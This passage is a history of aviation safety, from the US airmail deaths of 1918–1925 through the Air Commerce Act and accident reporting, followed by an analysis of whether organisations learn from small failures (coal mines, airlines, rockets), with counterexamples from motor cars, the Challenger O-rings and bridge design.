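The pilots sat in open cockpits with an altimeter, an airspeed indicator and a few engine gauges. They steered by looking over the side for rivers and railway tracks. Stunt pilots could wait for better weather, but airmail pilots were the first who had to fly to a schedule, according to Air Mail Pioneers, a group that keeps the service's records. In fog they flew very low. In notes reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *Crossing the Alleghenies in 1919*, the pilot Jack Knight described flying at 30 to 50 feet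 and 100 miles an hour when he could see no more than 100 feet ahead. At that speed, 147 feet a second, he had about two thirds of a second to avoid a hillside.

The Associated Press's *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants* reports 6,500 forced landings due to bad weather and mechanical trouble in the first five years of airmail. That is about one every 830 miles flown, or one every four trips, and about 190 for every death. Many of these landings were precursors, since engine failure and fog also caused fatal crashes.

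The service's main aircraft was the de Havilland DH-4, a surplus bomber. Smithsonian magazine's *Crash Course* describes a memo in which Otto Praeger, the official in charge of airmail, listed ten DH-4 accidents in twelve days. The landing gear crumpled on rough fields, and one aircraft broke in half. The Post Office opened its New York–Chicago route on 18 December 1918 and suspended it five days later. Contractors eventually made nearly 20 major changes to the DH-4, including steel strips in the fuselage, a heavier axle, larger wheels and a cockpit further back.

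Praeger, who was not a pilot, insisted on keeping the schedule. HistoryNet relates that in November 1918 two pilots, Eddie Gardner and Robert Shank, refused to leave Belmont field on Long Island in fog. The field manager agreed with them, but Praeger cabled back "Start the Mail Ship Without a Minute's Delay". Gardner tried, soon turned back, and Praeger fired both men. (The Post Office rehired them a couple of months later.)

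In July 1919, after 15 crashes in two weeks, Leon Smith refused to take off from the same field in fog. E. Hamilton Lee also refused, and then every mail pilot on the East Coast stopped flying. The press sided with the pilots, and the strike ended within a week. Officials in Washington gave up the power to decide whether it was safe to fly. USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* shows that Smith's employment ended on 21 July and Lee flew the mail until 1927.

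HistoryNet credits this concession with a large improvement in safety, but the death rate hardly fell the following year. The field managers and the pilots still wanted to get the mail out. According to Knight's notes, also published in Air & Space magazine's *Crossing the Alleghenies in 1919*, any pilot in 1919 would take off in fog rather than risk another aircraft flying in while he waited.

### Counting the dead

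Accounts of the airmail service give 34, 35 or 43 deaths. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* lists all 43 people, with their jobs and the dates and causes of their deaths. Thirty-four were pilots, the same 34 whom USPS marks as killed. The other nine were mechanics, helpers, a clerk and a division superintendent. HistoryNet gives 35 pilots without explaining the extra one. It also says that 20 of them died before 1920, which can't be right, because the list has only five pilots' deaths before that year.

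The roll includes people who died on test flights, ferry trips and two unauthorised flights, as well as two men killed by propellers on the ground. It leaves out the private contractors who began flying the mail in 1926.

*Development of Air Transport Activities* (1929), a survey in the trade magazine *Aviation*, gives the miles flown each year. Its percentages of scheduled miles flown nearly match the fiscal-year percentages in the memoirs of Will Hays, Postmaster General in 1921–22, so its years probably end on 30 June. The table groups deaths by those same years.

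| Year to 30 June | Miles flown | Pilots killed | All deaths | Deaths per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 160,066 | 2 | 3 | 18.7 |
| 1920 | 549,244 | 6 | 9 | 16.4 |
| 1921 | 1,554,985 | 13 | 17 | 10.9 |
| 1922 | 1,537,927 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1923 | 1,590,637 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1924 | 1,522,763 | 4 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 1925 | 2,076,764 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

The other three deaths came after June 1925, when the mileage figures seem to include the contractors.

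A newspaper report of 1921, *Air Mail Service Now in Third Year*, allows a rough check. It gives 19 deaths in 1,313,379 miles, which is

19 / 1.313 ≈ 14.5 deaths per million miles,

compared with 10.9 in the table. The periods differ slightly, since the service counted its years from May. The report also counts only miles flown with mail, although six of the 19 people died when no mail was aboard. Without those six the rate is 9.9. So a rate of somewhere between 10 and 15 looks right for the worst year.

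### Why did the death rate fall so suddenly?

Airmail deaths fell from 17 in 1921 to one in 1922, while the mileage hardly changed. Pilots flew 94 percent of their scheduled miles in 1922, up from 85 percent the year before, so the drop did not come from staying on the ground more often.

One bad type of aircraft explains part of the fall. The Post Office blamed seven of the 19 deaths in its third year on a defect in a type it had since discarded. The roll lists seven deaths in aircraft marked JL, a metal monoplane of German design. Two JLs caught fire in the air within a fortnight in September 1920, killing four men. The service was still flying the type the following February, when a third crashed and killed three more, though the roll lists the cause of that crash as unknown. Without the JL deaths, there were still ten in 1921.

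Officials had another explanation in 1922. They thought the pilots had grown used to their routes, according to *Air Mail Completes Year Without a Single Fatality* (1922). The dates of employment in the USPS list support this explanation. Of the 21 pilots killed before July 1921, 13 had been with the service for less than six months, including John Charlton, who had been there five days. Of the 13 killed later, only one had served for less than six months in total. The Post Office had hired dozens of new pilots in the summer of 1920 to open the transcontinental route, and by 1922 those who remained had flown it for a year or more. Nobody recorded how many miles the newcomers flew, so the list can't show how much inexperience added to the danger. The weaker pilots may also have left or died by 1922, which would have lowered the death rate even if the others had not improved.

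Route changes may have helped too. Hays writes in *The Memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955) that the Post Office dropped almost every side route in 1921 to concentrate on the transcontinental one. Pilots should have found the ground easier to learn by flying over it repeatedly.

Several better-known improvements came too late to explain the sudden fall:

- **Aircraft.** All eleven people who died from July 1921 to June 1925 were in de Havillands. The Douglas mail plane, which was faster and had a longer range, entered service only in 1926. The strengthened DH-4 and more reliable engines probably contributed, but their effects are hard to date.
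- **Lighted airways.** The Post Office secured money for a national chain of beacons only in 1923. By the end of 1924 the beacons ran from Cleveland to Rock Springs, Wyoming, and by summer 1925 they covered the whole transcontinental route.
- **Radio.** Radio beacons that told a pilot whether he was on course came into use in the late 1920s, after the Post Office had stopped flying.

Better weather reports can't be the main reason the death rate fell either. Before July 1921, six of the 29 deaths involved fog, snow, rain or poor visibility, a rate of 2.6 per million miles. Over the next four years, two did, a rate of 0.3. The rate for all other deaths fell in nearly the same proportion, from 10.2 to 1.3 per million miles.

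The beacons let the service fly at night without a new wave of deaths. In February 1921, before there were any beacons, Praeger staged day-and-night flights across the country to win funding for lighting, and one of his pilots died. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* records one fatal accident in 1925, over 839,044 miles of night flying and 1,681,350 miles of day flying.

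The low death rate in 1922 is weak evidence because, with so few deaths, chance can change the rate considerably. The rate rose again in the next two years. Time reported that Army airmen lost one life for every 505,192 miles in 1923 and called the Air Mail's record much better, but the roll lists six Air Mail deaths that year, or roughly one for every 260,000 miles. Over the four years as a whole, the mail service did only slightly better than the Army's figure.

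### What the Air Commerce Act required

President Coolidge signed the *Air Commerce Act of 1926* on 20 May. The law gave the Secretary of Commerce several powers that the mail service had shown to be useful, and extended them to private flying.

He had to register aircraft and rate them as airworthy. For new applications, he could demand design calculations and details of the materials, and he could order further inspections once an aircraft was in service. He could accept reports from the manufacturer's own qualified employees, so government inspectors did not have to examine every machine. He also had to examine pilots and other airmen, set traffic rules and issue certificates. Anyone whose certificate he refused or withdrew could ask for a public hearing.

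The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let the Secretary of Commerce take over the Post Office's airways and build beacons and other navigation aids along new ones, though he could not build airports. The Weather Bureau had to supply forecasts and warnings for flyers. The Secretary also had to "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents" in civil flying.

The first regulations followed on 31 December. The Federal Aviation Administration's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, an account of the first official to run the system, says the regulations required licences for aircraft in interstate commerce, their pilots and the mechanics who repaired them. Owners and airmen who failed to apply in time faced a $500 fine. By June 1929 seven radio beacons marked continuous courses from Omaha to New York and from Key West to Havana.

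### Who wanted the law?

The Post Office could protect its own pilots without an Act of Congress, because it employed them, owned the aircraft and could ground either. It could not control private flyers or, once Congress authorised private airmail contracts in 1925, the companies that would carry the mail.

Many of those companies wanted federal rules. According to the FAA, people with commercial interests in air transport pressed for safety standards because they feared that unlicensed pilots and uninspected aircraft would cause disasters. Industry leaders believed that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal action, according to an FAA history of the agency's first chief counsel. Bauranov notes that manufacturers also had to overcome the public's fear of flying. In 1925, a committee of the Commerce Department and the American Engineering Council complained that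 flying lacked a definite legal status and a settled government policy.

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, helped to organise this demand. He encouraged the industry to work out solutions through trade associations, which would then cooperate with the government (Lee 1984, *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*). Hoover claimed in 1921 that aviation was the only industry interested in being regulated. Lee calls this hyperbole, but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted federal rules. The historian Nick Komons, quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, credits much of the Act's passage to Coolidge's political skill.

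Insurers also had a reason to want the rules, since they could not price a risk that nobody had measured. *Policies of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* urged aviation companies, insurers and the government to collect proper statistics so that insurers could set rates. Frederick Hoffman, a consulting statistician for the Prudential insurance company, cited the airmail's improved record, not its early deaths, to argue that flying was becoming safer. In a newspaper report, *Million Miles Flown for Each Fatality in U.S*, he also welcomed federal inspection of aircraft and examination of pilots.

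The deaths were at most an indirect cause of the Air Commerce Act of 1926, since they were most frequent around 1921, five years before it passed. The mail service contributed trained pilots, a lighted route and evidence that regular flying could be fairly safe, and the prospect of a market gave people a reason to ask for a law.

Airlines grew quickly once they had both. *Aviation* counted only 6,000 passengers in 1926. Mail routes grew from 2,813 miles at the end of 1925 to 24,088 miles by July 1929. Much of the learning therefore came before flying spread, as the optimists would predict. But unusual conditions helped. A single operator with a few dozen aircraft could see all its accidents, the taxpayer paid for them, and nearly everyone who died was an employee.

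After the Act, scheduled flights were safer than other civil flights. Official figures printed in Time for the second half of 1929 work out at one death per 1.06 million miles for a traveller on scheduled flights and one per 370,000 miles on other civil flights. For the first half of 1930, the figures in Time's *1.66% Safer* work out at one per 2.82 million miles on scheduled flights, while the risk on other flights was about the same as before. Half-yearly figures vary a lot, but licensing alone evidently did less for private flying than licensing, airways and company discipline together did for the airlines.

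### Who should investigate a crash?

The 1926 Act gave the Commerce Department a conflict of interest, because the department ran the beacons, licensed the pilots and investigated crashes in which its own beacons or inspectors might have been at fault. This became a public issue after an airliner crash in Missouri in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department mainly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids.

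Investigators were also starting to look beyond mechanical failure. *Preliminary Analysis of Accidents in Scheduled Air Commerce*, a study of airline accidents from January 1934 to February 1938, found that most had other causes. It looked for underlying causes so that they could be removed.

The U.S. *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* moved federal regulation to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority, where a three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents separately from the officials who made the rules. The board lasted only until 1940, when a reorganisation gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also made safety rules. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The NTSB can't order anyone to fix anything. It publishes its findings and recommends remedies, much as Britain's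 railway inspectors did, but the FAA can turn its recommendations into rules.

### Reporting accidents that did not happen

A near miss leaves no wreckage, so investigators learn of it only if somebody tells them, and pilots who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

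The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 as a response to this problem, but only after a disaster. The system made it possible to learn from near misses. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which neither regulates airlines nor punishes pilots. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

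The effect of reporting on the accident rate is hard to see. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, found that accidents per departure on large US airlines fell by 5.6 percent a year in the 1960s and 8.2 percent a year in the 1970s, then levelled off after 1980. He credits jets and better air traffic control for the improvement in the 1960s, and thinks the rate levelled off for lack of new technology. Reporting may still have prevented accidents that growing traffic would otherwise have caused.

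Passengers' risk fell further than the accident rate. Savage reports that about 110 airline passengers died each year in both the early 1950s and the mid-1990s, although travel had grown almost 35-fold. Longer flights account for some of this, because most accidents happen during take-off or landing. Accidents also became more survivable, killing an average of 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the 1990s.

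The longer comparison is even more striking. In 1939, an unusually good year for the time, US airlines had nine passenger deaths in about 733 million passenger-miles, according to Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940). That is 12.3 deaths per billion passenger-miles. From 2010 to 2024, accidents on scheduled flights by the larger US airlines killed two passengers. A collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 then killed 60 passengers and seven crew. Taking a round trillion passenger-miles a year, the rate for 2010 to 2025 is

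62 / 16,000 ≈ 0.004 deaths per billion passenger-miles,

or about 3,000 times lower than in 1939.

Close encounters also preceded the 2025 collision. The NTSB found that airliners and helicopters near that airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Before the collision, the FAA had access to records of these encounters but left the helicopter route in place.

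## Do accident records show that organisations learn from small failures?

Accident records show that organisations learn from failures, but the evidence is much stronger for large failures than for small ones. In American coal mines, a fatal accident cut the risk of another at the same mine by about 85 percent over the next two years, while a minor accident cut the risk of a fatal one by 7 percent, and only for a year. Airlines also seem to have learned from lesser events, but several well-known studies of learning from failure use methods similar to one that produces apparent learning even from random data. Even where organisations do learn, accidents can increase if use grows quickly enough.

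### The learning curve

Manufacturers usually find that the more they have made of something, the less each new one costs. On a graph with logarithmic scales, cost against total output is roughly a straight line. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, suggest that accidents may follow the same pattern. For an accident rate r, the curve is

r(E) = r₁ × E^(−b).

E is cumulative exposure, meaning all use since the technology began. r₁ is the rate when E equals one unit, and b is the speed of learning. Each time E doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^(−b).

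Suppose that b is 0.3 and yearly use doubles every year. After a few years of this, cumulative exposure also doubles every year, so the accident rate is multiplied by

2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81,

a fall of 19 percent a year. But there is twice as much use, so the number of accidents is multiplied by

2 × 0.81 ≈ 1.62,

a rise of 62 percent a year. In general, if use grows by a factor of g each year, the number of accidents changes by a factor of g^(1−b). Experience alone brings the number down only if b is greater than 1, which means that the rate more than halves with every doubling of experience. If b is below 1, faster growth makes the rate fall faster and the number of accidents rise faster.

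Once use stops growing, the number of accidents falls at any positive b, but slowly. If use is constant from the start, cumulative exposure doubles between the tenth year and the twentieth. At b = 0.3, the accident rate therefore falls by 19 percent over those ten years, a fall that took one year for the fast-growing technology.

The mileage and explosion rates in Langlois and colleagues imply a b of roughly 0.4 for explosions on western steamboats before the 1852 law. American airlines did much better. Savage found that yearly passenger deaths were about the same in the mid-1990s as in the early 1950s, despite far more travel, which implies a b of about 1 if travel grew steadily.

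The formula probably overestimates how much safer a technology becomes when it spreads fast. It predicts the same improvement from a million hours of use whether they take a decade or a month, but the learning cycle takes time however many machines are running.

### How far did accident rates fall?

The motor vehicle figures below are National Safety Council estimates that Langlois and colleagues reprint. The accident rates per departure are from Haunschild and Sullivan. The other rows contain rates from the earlier cases, some of them converted.

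| Technology | Unit | Earlier rate | Later rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western steamboats | Boiler-explosion deaths per million person-miles | 0.20 (1825–29) | 0.028 (1853–60) | 86% |
| British railways | Passenger injuries per million journeys | 3.4 (1874) | 0.85 (1886) | 75% |
| US Air Mail | Deaths per million miles flown | 18.7 (1919) | 1.0 (1925) | 95% |
| US motor vehicles | Deaths per million vehicle-miles | 0.182 (1923–27) | 0.026 (1987) | 86% |
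| US airlines | Passenger deaths per million passenger-miles | 0.0123 (1939) | 0.000004 (2010–25) | 99.97% |
| American Airlines | Accidents per million departures | 24.8 (1957–60) | 3.8 (1981–86) | 85% |

The rates in different rows are not comparable because their units differ. A vehicle-mile is one mile driven by one vehicle, however many people are in it. If the average car of the 1920s carried 1.5 people, the rate of 0.182 per vehicle-mile was 0.12 per person-mile.

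Even rates in the same unit can mislead. Langlois and colleagues give 0.057 deaths per million passenger-miles for American railroads in 1900, which is lower than the rate for steamboat boilers in the 1840s. But the railroad figure excludes employees, whose deaths outnumbered passengers' by ten to one. Including employees raises the figure to about 0.63, though many of them presumably worked on freight trains.

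The percentages are safer to compare because the units cancel out. Steamboats and motor vehicles had the same percentage fall, but it took about thirty years for steamboats and about sixty for motor vehicles. The motor vehicle death rate also fell unevenly, by 8 percent between 1957 and 1967 and by 39 percent over the next ten years, whereas a learning curve would be smooth. Accident rates at individual airlines were even more erratic. United's fell from 11.5 per million departures in the late 1950s to 1.6 around 1980, then rose to 4.5.

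These long-run figures combine any effect of learning from accidents with the effects of other changes over the same years, such as new materials, laws and medicine. To separate them, researchers have compared organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

### What coal mines learned, and forgot

In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) examines 938 fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006, using data on 20,864 mines. He concludes that mining companies learned from their own disasters and from other companies'.

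After a fatal accident, the risk of another at the same mine was about 85 percent lower for two years. The benefit then faded and was gone after about five years. After a minor accident, the risk of a fatal one was 7 percent lower for a year, and then the benefit disappeared.

This looks bad for the idea that small accidents teach enough to prevent large ones, but minor accidents are also far more common. If their effects multiply, 26 minor accidents in a year would reduce the risk by

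1 − 0.93^26 ≈ 85 percent,

as much as one fatal accident. The published percentages don't settle whether the effects do multiply, or whether a mine's tenth minor accident teaches as much as its first.

A fatal accident at one mine also reduced the risk at other American mines, by about 2.5 to 3 percent. That seems negligible next to 85 percent, but there were thousands of other mines. An average mine had a fatal accident once in 250 years, a risk of 0.4 percent a year. Reducing this by 85 percent for two years prevents

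0.85 × 0.004 × 2 ≈ 0.007 accidents.

The whole country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 to 3 percent reduction everywhere prevents about one a year. Mines that have had a fatal accident are probably more dangerous than average, so the first figure is too low, but hardly by a factor of 150. Most of the benefit therefore came from accidents at other mines. The effect on other mines grew stronger three or four years after the accident, which BYU attributes to tighter regulation.

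Madsen could not establish how the mines learned. He guesses that a death reminds miners to follow existing safety procedures. That would explain why the effect faded, since 37 percent of mine employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the workforce remains after five years. Devices such as automatic brakes and door interlocks should preserve a lesson longer than memory does, because they keep working after the people who remember the accident have left.

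Accidents may also fall because mines produce less coal. *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014) reports that after a disaster, mines in the same state had fewer of the less severe accidents but produced less, with losses of more than a billion dollars. It found no significant effect on mine activity nationwide.

### Airlines with varied accidents learned more

Haunschild and Sullivan followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997, using 1,346 accidents and incidents from the National Transportation Safety Board's database. Incidents are lesser events that affected safety or could have done so, and many were near misses. The researchers compared each airline's yearly number of events per 100,000 departures with its record over the previous three years. They gave older events less weight and allowed for the airline's size, age and profits.

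Each additional recent event was associated with 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The average was about 4, so this is a reduction of only about 1 percent.

The variety of causes mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. If all the causes are of one kind, H is 0, and if four kinds are equally common, H is 1.39. They averaged H over an airline's recent events, again giving older ones less weight. An increase of one standard deviation in this average went with about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 22 percent of the average rate.

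An airline executive gave an example of how this might work. A pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the aircraft. Within a year, mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents were so different, the airline looked for something they had in common instead of taking the obvious course of blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. It found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made everyone hurry.

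When Haunschild and Sullivan measured variety across all of an airline's events, the effect of the number of events shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. So airlines may learn little just from having many failures. Airlines that had made many errors of one kind did make fewer of that kind later, but only in accidents with a single cause.

This study does not make clear whether airlines learned more from small or large events. Across all airlines, those with more severe past events went on to have more events, perhaps because they were more dangerous airlines. Among specialists, which flew mostly one type of aircraft, those with more severe past events went on to have fewer. Haunschild and Sullivan also analysed accidents and incidents separately, comparing accidents with earlier accidents and incidents with earlier incidents. They did not test whether airlines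 with more incidents went on to have fewer accidents, which would have been the most direct test of the optimists' claim.

Airlines with varied fleets improved as the whole industry flew more miles, which may mean they learned from other airlines' accidents. But the industry's total mileage rises every year, so better aircraft or stricter rules could also explain the improvement. The study also leaves unclear how fast the lessons faded. Giving less weight to older events fitted the data best, but most of the results were similar when all events were weighted equally.

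### Railroads and rockets

How much railroads learned from one another seems to have depended on how well they were doing. Dahlin and Baum (2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate it was aiming for. A railroad learned more from its own operations and accidents when the two were close, and more from those of other railroads when they were far apart. Managers who are satisfied with their record may miss warnings from elsewhere.

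In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways a railroad can learn from accidents. It can analyse its own accidents, copy what other railroads did after theirs, follow an outside agency's recommendations about a particular accident, or obey new rules based on the agency's study of many accidents. The last two require independent investigations, such as those the Board of Trade's inspectors carried out in Britain.

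Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot those lessons more slowly. Desai said that knowledge from failure lasted for years. The size of the failure also affected how well the organisations learned. A failed launch is usually an expensive public event, so this is mainly evidence about large failures.

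Organisations may not count small failures as failures. In the University of Colorado Denver's news release about the study, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai contrasts two space shuttle flights. On a flight of *Atlantis*, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but NASA classed the flight as a success and there was little investigation. On *Columbia*'s last flight, in 2003, insulation broke off again, and the shuttle was destroyed with its crew of seven. NASA then suspended shuttle flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes. *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure* (2020), the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of a research review, uses the term "spurious successes" for cases like the *Atlantis* flight, where a faulty process still turns out well.

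### Learning that isn't there

Researchers who observe organisations at work think organisations learn less from failure. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, think part of the disagreement comes from a common statistical method, which uses an organisation's running totals of successes and failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail.

They tried the regression on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure, so there was no learning to find. The regression still estimated that each past failure made another one less likely. Attempts with the same number of earlier failures form a run of successes that ends with a failure, because the next attempt has one more failure before it. Within each run the failure comes after all the successes, so the regression associates past successes with a higher chance of failure. But the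 number of past successes keeps growing throughout the simulation while the failure rate stays flat. The regression can fit both facts only by estimating that past failures lower the chance of failure.

The usual significance tests are also unreliable for running totals, producing false positives far more often than the intended 5 percent of the time.

Bennett and Snyder then looked at American liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. The standard method appeared to show that hospitals learned from these deaths, but it produced an effect about twice as large from random data. They also tested whether a death affected the same hospital's next transplant, using 111,599 operations between 1989 and 2011. After a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 1.9 percent, compared with the usual 1.1 percent, though the margin of error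 was wide. Deaths two to ten transplants earlier made no clear difference.

This is good evidence against quick learning, but the test could easily miss slow learning. Transplants at a hospital were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them cover about three months. The aviation reporting system that followed the crash of TWA Flight 514 began more than a year later.

Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railroad and rocket studies among those with similar methods, but do not claim to have refuted them, because the studies differ in details that may reduce the problem. For example, Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years' events, which is close to the remedy that Bennett and Snyder recommend. Haunschild and Sullivan's results are therefore probably more reliable than results based on running totals.

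### Other reasons why a record might improve

Accidents can fall after a bad year by chance, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Imagine 1,000 identical factories, each with a 10 percent chance of an accident every year. About 100 have one this year, and about 10 of those have another next year. Accidents at the 100 factories have fallen by 90 percent, although nobody has learned anything. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare each organisation with its usual accident rate instead of its worst year. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain Madsen's findings on coal mines, because it would return the risk to its usual level straight away. Madsen found that the risk dropped below that level and took years to rise back.

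A fatal crash is hard to hide, but the number of small failures on record depends on how hard people look for them. Haunschild and Sullivan began with 1983 because accident reporting changed that year. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration introduced a computerised surveillance system, and the number of reported incidents rose substantially. An airline may also appear to be getting worse because it has started to take near misses seriously and reports more of them, or better because it discourages reports.

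An industry's accident rate can fall because its most dangerous companies close, even if none of the others improves. Airlines failed and merged throughout the years that Haunschild and Sullivan studied. Whole technologies drop out too. The Post Office discarded its JL monoplanes after a series of fatal crashes, and hydrogen passenger airships disappeared after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Every technology in the table above stayed in use long enough to become safer, so we can't use the table to estimate how likely a new technology is to become safer.

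## When does trial and error fail to produce safety?

Trial and error fails when people can't see a danger until it has done great harm, or when they can see it but have too little reason or power to remove it. Motor cars, the Space Shuttle and large bridges each had one of these problems despite people's years of experience with them. The optimists seldom cite such cases, because writers looking for a precedent usually pick a technology that became safe.

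### Choosing the successes

Suppose 100 new technologies cause accidents in their early years. Sixty become safe, people abandon 25, and 15 stay dangerous. Early accidents therefore lead to safety in at most 60 percent of cases, but a historian who studies only the 60 safe technologies will find early accidents in every one and may conclude that early accidents lead to safety.

The usual list of technologies leaves out asbestos, among others. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how American regulators handled five technological risks, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) report that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate and that evidence against asbestos took longer. Many countries eventually banned asbestos instead of learning to use it safely.

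Critics also choose their cases, and an airship fire is easier to remember than a machine that caused little trouble. Since nobody has a complete list of technologies, it is more useful to ask how the cases that went well differed from those that went badly.

### Motor cars

Car crashes were frequent and impossible to overlook, but for decades American police, courts and safety campaigns mostly asked which driver was to blame. Often a driver was, but what causes a crash is not always what kills the people in it. When a car hits a wall, its occupants keep moving until something stops them, and in the cars of the 1950s that was often a metal dashboard or a rigid steering column.

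The average deceleration of someone in a crash is

deceleration = speed² / (2 × stopping distance).

In a crash at 30 miles an hour, a belted passenger who stops over two feet as the front of the car crumples decelerates at about 15 times gravity. An unbelted passenger who hits the dashboard and stops within two inches decelerates at about 180 times gravity.

Researchers understood the principle long before carmakers had to apply it. In 1942 the American engineer Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and concluded that survival depended largely on how the force was spread over the body and over time. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, and seat belts were required two years later. The motor death rate then fell much faster than it had in the previous decade, though lower speed limits in the 1970s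 also helped.

The remedies cost little for each life they saved. Morone and Woodhouse reprint estimates that seat belts cost $80,000 per life saved and the car safety improvements of 1966 to 1970 cost $130,000, compared with $4 million for a nuclear reactor's containment building.

So the learning cycle stalled at the second step, finding the cause, and again at spreading the remedy. Carmakers had little reason to hurry, because motorists and their insurers paid for most of the injuries. Even after 1968, seat belts protected only the people who wore them, and no state required people to wear them until New York passed a law in 1984.

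### The Space Shuttle

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the Shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. In 1977, four years before the first flight, two NASA engineers found that pressure opened a gap in the joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected the opposite. According to Physics Today, the engineers urged a redesign, but NASA rejected their advice.

On some later flights, hot gas eroded the first O-ring, but the second held. Engineers studied the damage and tried remedies, including a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the fixes seemed to work because the Shuttle kept returning safely. By 1985, O-ring problems occurred regularly. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* took off in unusually cold weather, a booster joint failed, and all seven people aboard died.

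The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened at NASA the normalization of deviance. When people see a departure from the design several times without a disaster, they come to accept it as normal and judge the next, slightly larger departure against that new standard. Her later paper *System Effects* explains why the warnings were hard to interpret. Flights with damage alternated with flights that had little or none, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Damage that occurred in very unusual conditions seemed unlikely to happen again. Once damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as they had predicted.

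The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example of this reasoning in an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of its full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the ring to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had failed, just as a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam would, even if the bridge were still standing.

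The Shuttle's record of 24 successful flights was also weaker evidence than it looked. If the chance of disaster on each flight is p, the chance of surviving 24 flights is (1 − p)^24. For a shuttle that fails once in 25 flights on average, this is

0.96^24 ≈ 38 percent.

A shuttle that fails once in ten flights would still have about an 8 percent chance of such a record.

Vaughan and the commission disagree about what the managers were thinking. The commission's report, as she quotes it, says they took growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan replies, in a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineers and managers had analysed the damage and sincerely believed it was safe to fly. This matters because replacing managers might stop reckless gambling, but new managers could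 make the same honest mistake.

NASA's later history supports Vaughan's argument. The managers responsible for the decision to launch *Challenger* retired early or moved to other jobs, yet NASA lost *Columbia* in 2003 after years of treating damage from falling foam much as it had treated O-ring damage before *Challenger*.

The Presidential Commission found that some of the people who approved the *Challenger* launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's first written advice not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference where NASA and Thiokol discussed the launch the night before. Vaughan puts more weight on what she calls structural secrecy. Senior officials in NASA's four-level launch review relied on engineering analysis from the project staff, who had already accepted the O-ring erosion, so each level of review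 passed on the same mistake.

NASA could learn from a precursor that looked dangerous enough, as when it grounded the Shuttle to repair a cracked fuel duct. With the O-rings, people noticed the damage and understood much of its cause, but they did not adopt an adequate remedy before *Challenger* was lost. The commission then recommended an organisational remedy, a headquarters safety office with its own money and authority over NASA's other safety offices. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still depended for funds on the programmes they were supposed to check.

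### Bridges

When a bridge stays up, its designer learns little about how close it came to falling. If several bridges of one type succeed, the next designer has some reason to make a longer or lighter one, which saves money and may be safe, but eventually someone builds one that is too long or too light to stand.

Part of the difficulty is that strength and weight grow at different rates. An article that AISC (2006), an American steel construction institute, published on failures of this kind goes back to Galileo, who told of large ships and obelisks breaking up although their builders had copied the proportions of smaller ones that worked. If a builder makes every dimension of a structure k times larger, its weight grows by k³ and the area of material carrying it grows by only k². The stress from its own weight is therefore

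stress ∝ k³ / k² = k.

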